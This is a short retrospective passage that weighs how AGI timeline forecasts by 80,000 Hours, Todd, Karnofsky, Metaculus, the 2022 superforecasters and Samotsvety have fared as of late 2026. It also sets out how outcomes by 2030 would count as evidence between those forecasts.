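The record so far favors 80,000 Hours' 2025 case for AGI by 2030 over the researcher and superforecaster dates it disputed. Todd's article predicted that the main drivers of progress would keep working through 2028, and as of late 2026 they have. Of his predictions for the end of 2026, he now counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow. *AI 2027* also looks far better than its critics expected, although events have mostly run behind its schedule.

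Karnofsky's forecasts for Open Philanthropy look cautious in retrospect. No evidence counts against his "at least 10%" by 2036, but his 50% by 2060 matched the researchers' HLMI date, so the evidence that their date was too late also applies to his. Much of the progress that 80,000 Hours forecast in 2022 for "the next few decades" came within four years, but the forecast was so loose that the organization deserves little credit for being right.

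Anyone who presented Metaculus's 2026 date for weak AGI as the date for human-like AI made a poor prediction, because even the weak AGI question was still open after that date.

The period covered by the retracted April 2022 alarm ends in April 2029. Even then, readers may disagree about whether the alarm was right, because it included no test for judging that.

What happens by the end of 2030 will only partly settle the 80,000 Hours case. Todd gave AI with transformative effects about a 50% chance by then, while the 2022 superforecasters gave their four-test AI less than 5%. If both events happen in time, that will be strong evidence for Todd's view over theirs, because he gave the outcome at least ten times the probability they did. If neither happens, that will be only mild evidence against his view, because they gave that outcome about twice the probability he did. Samotsvety's 31% is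 so close to Todd's 50% that neither outcome would be much evidence about which of those two forecasts was better.
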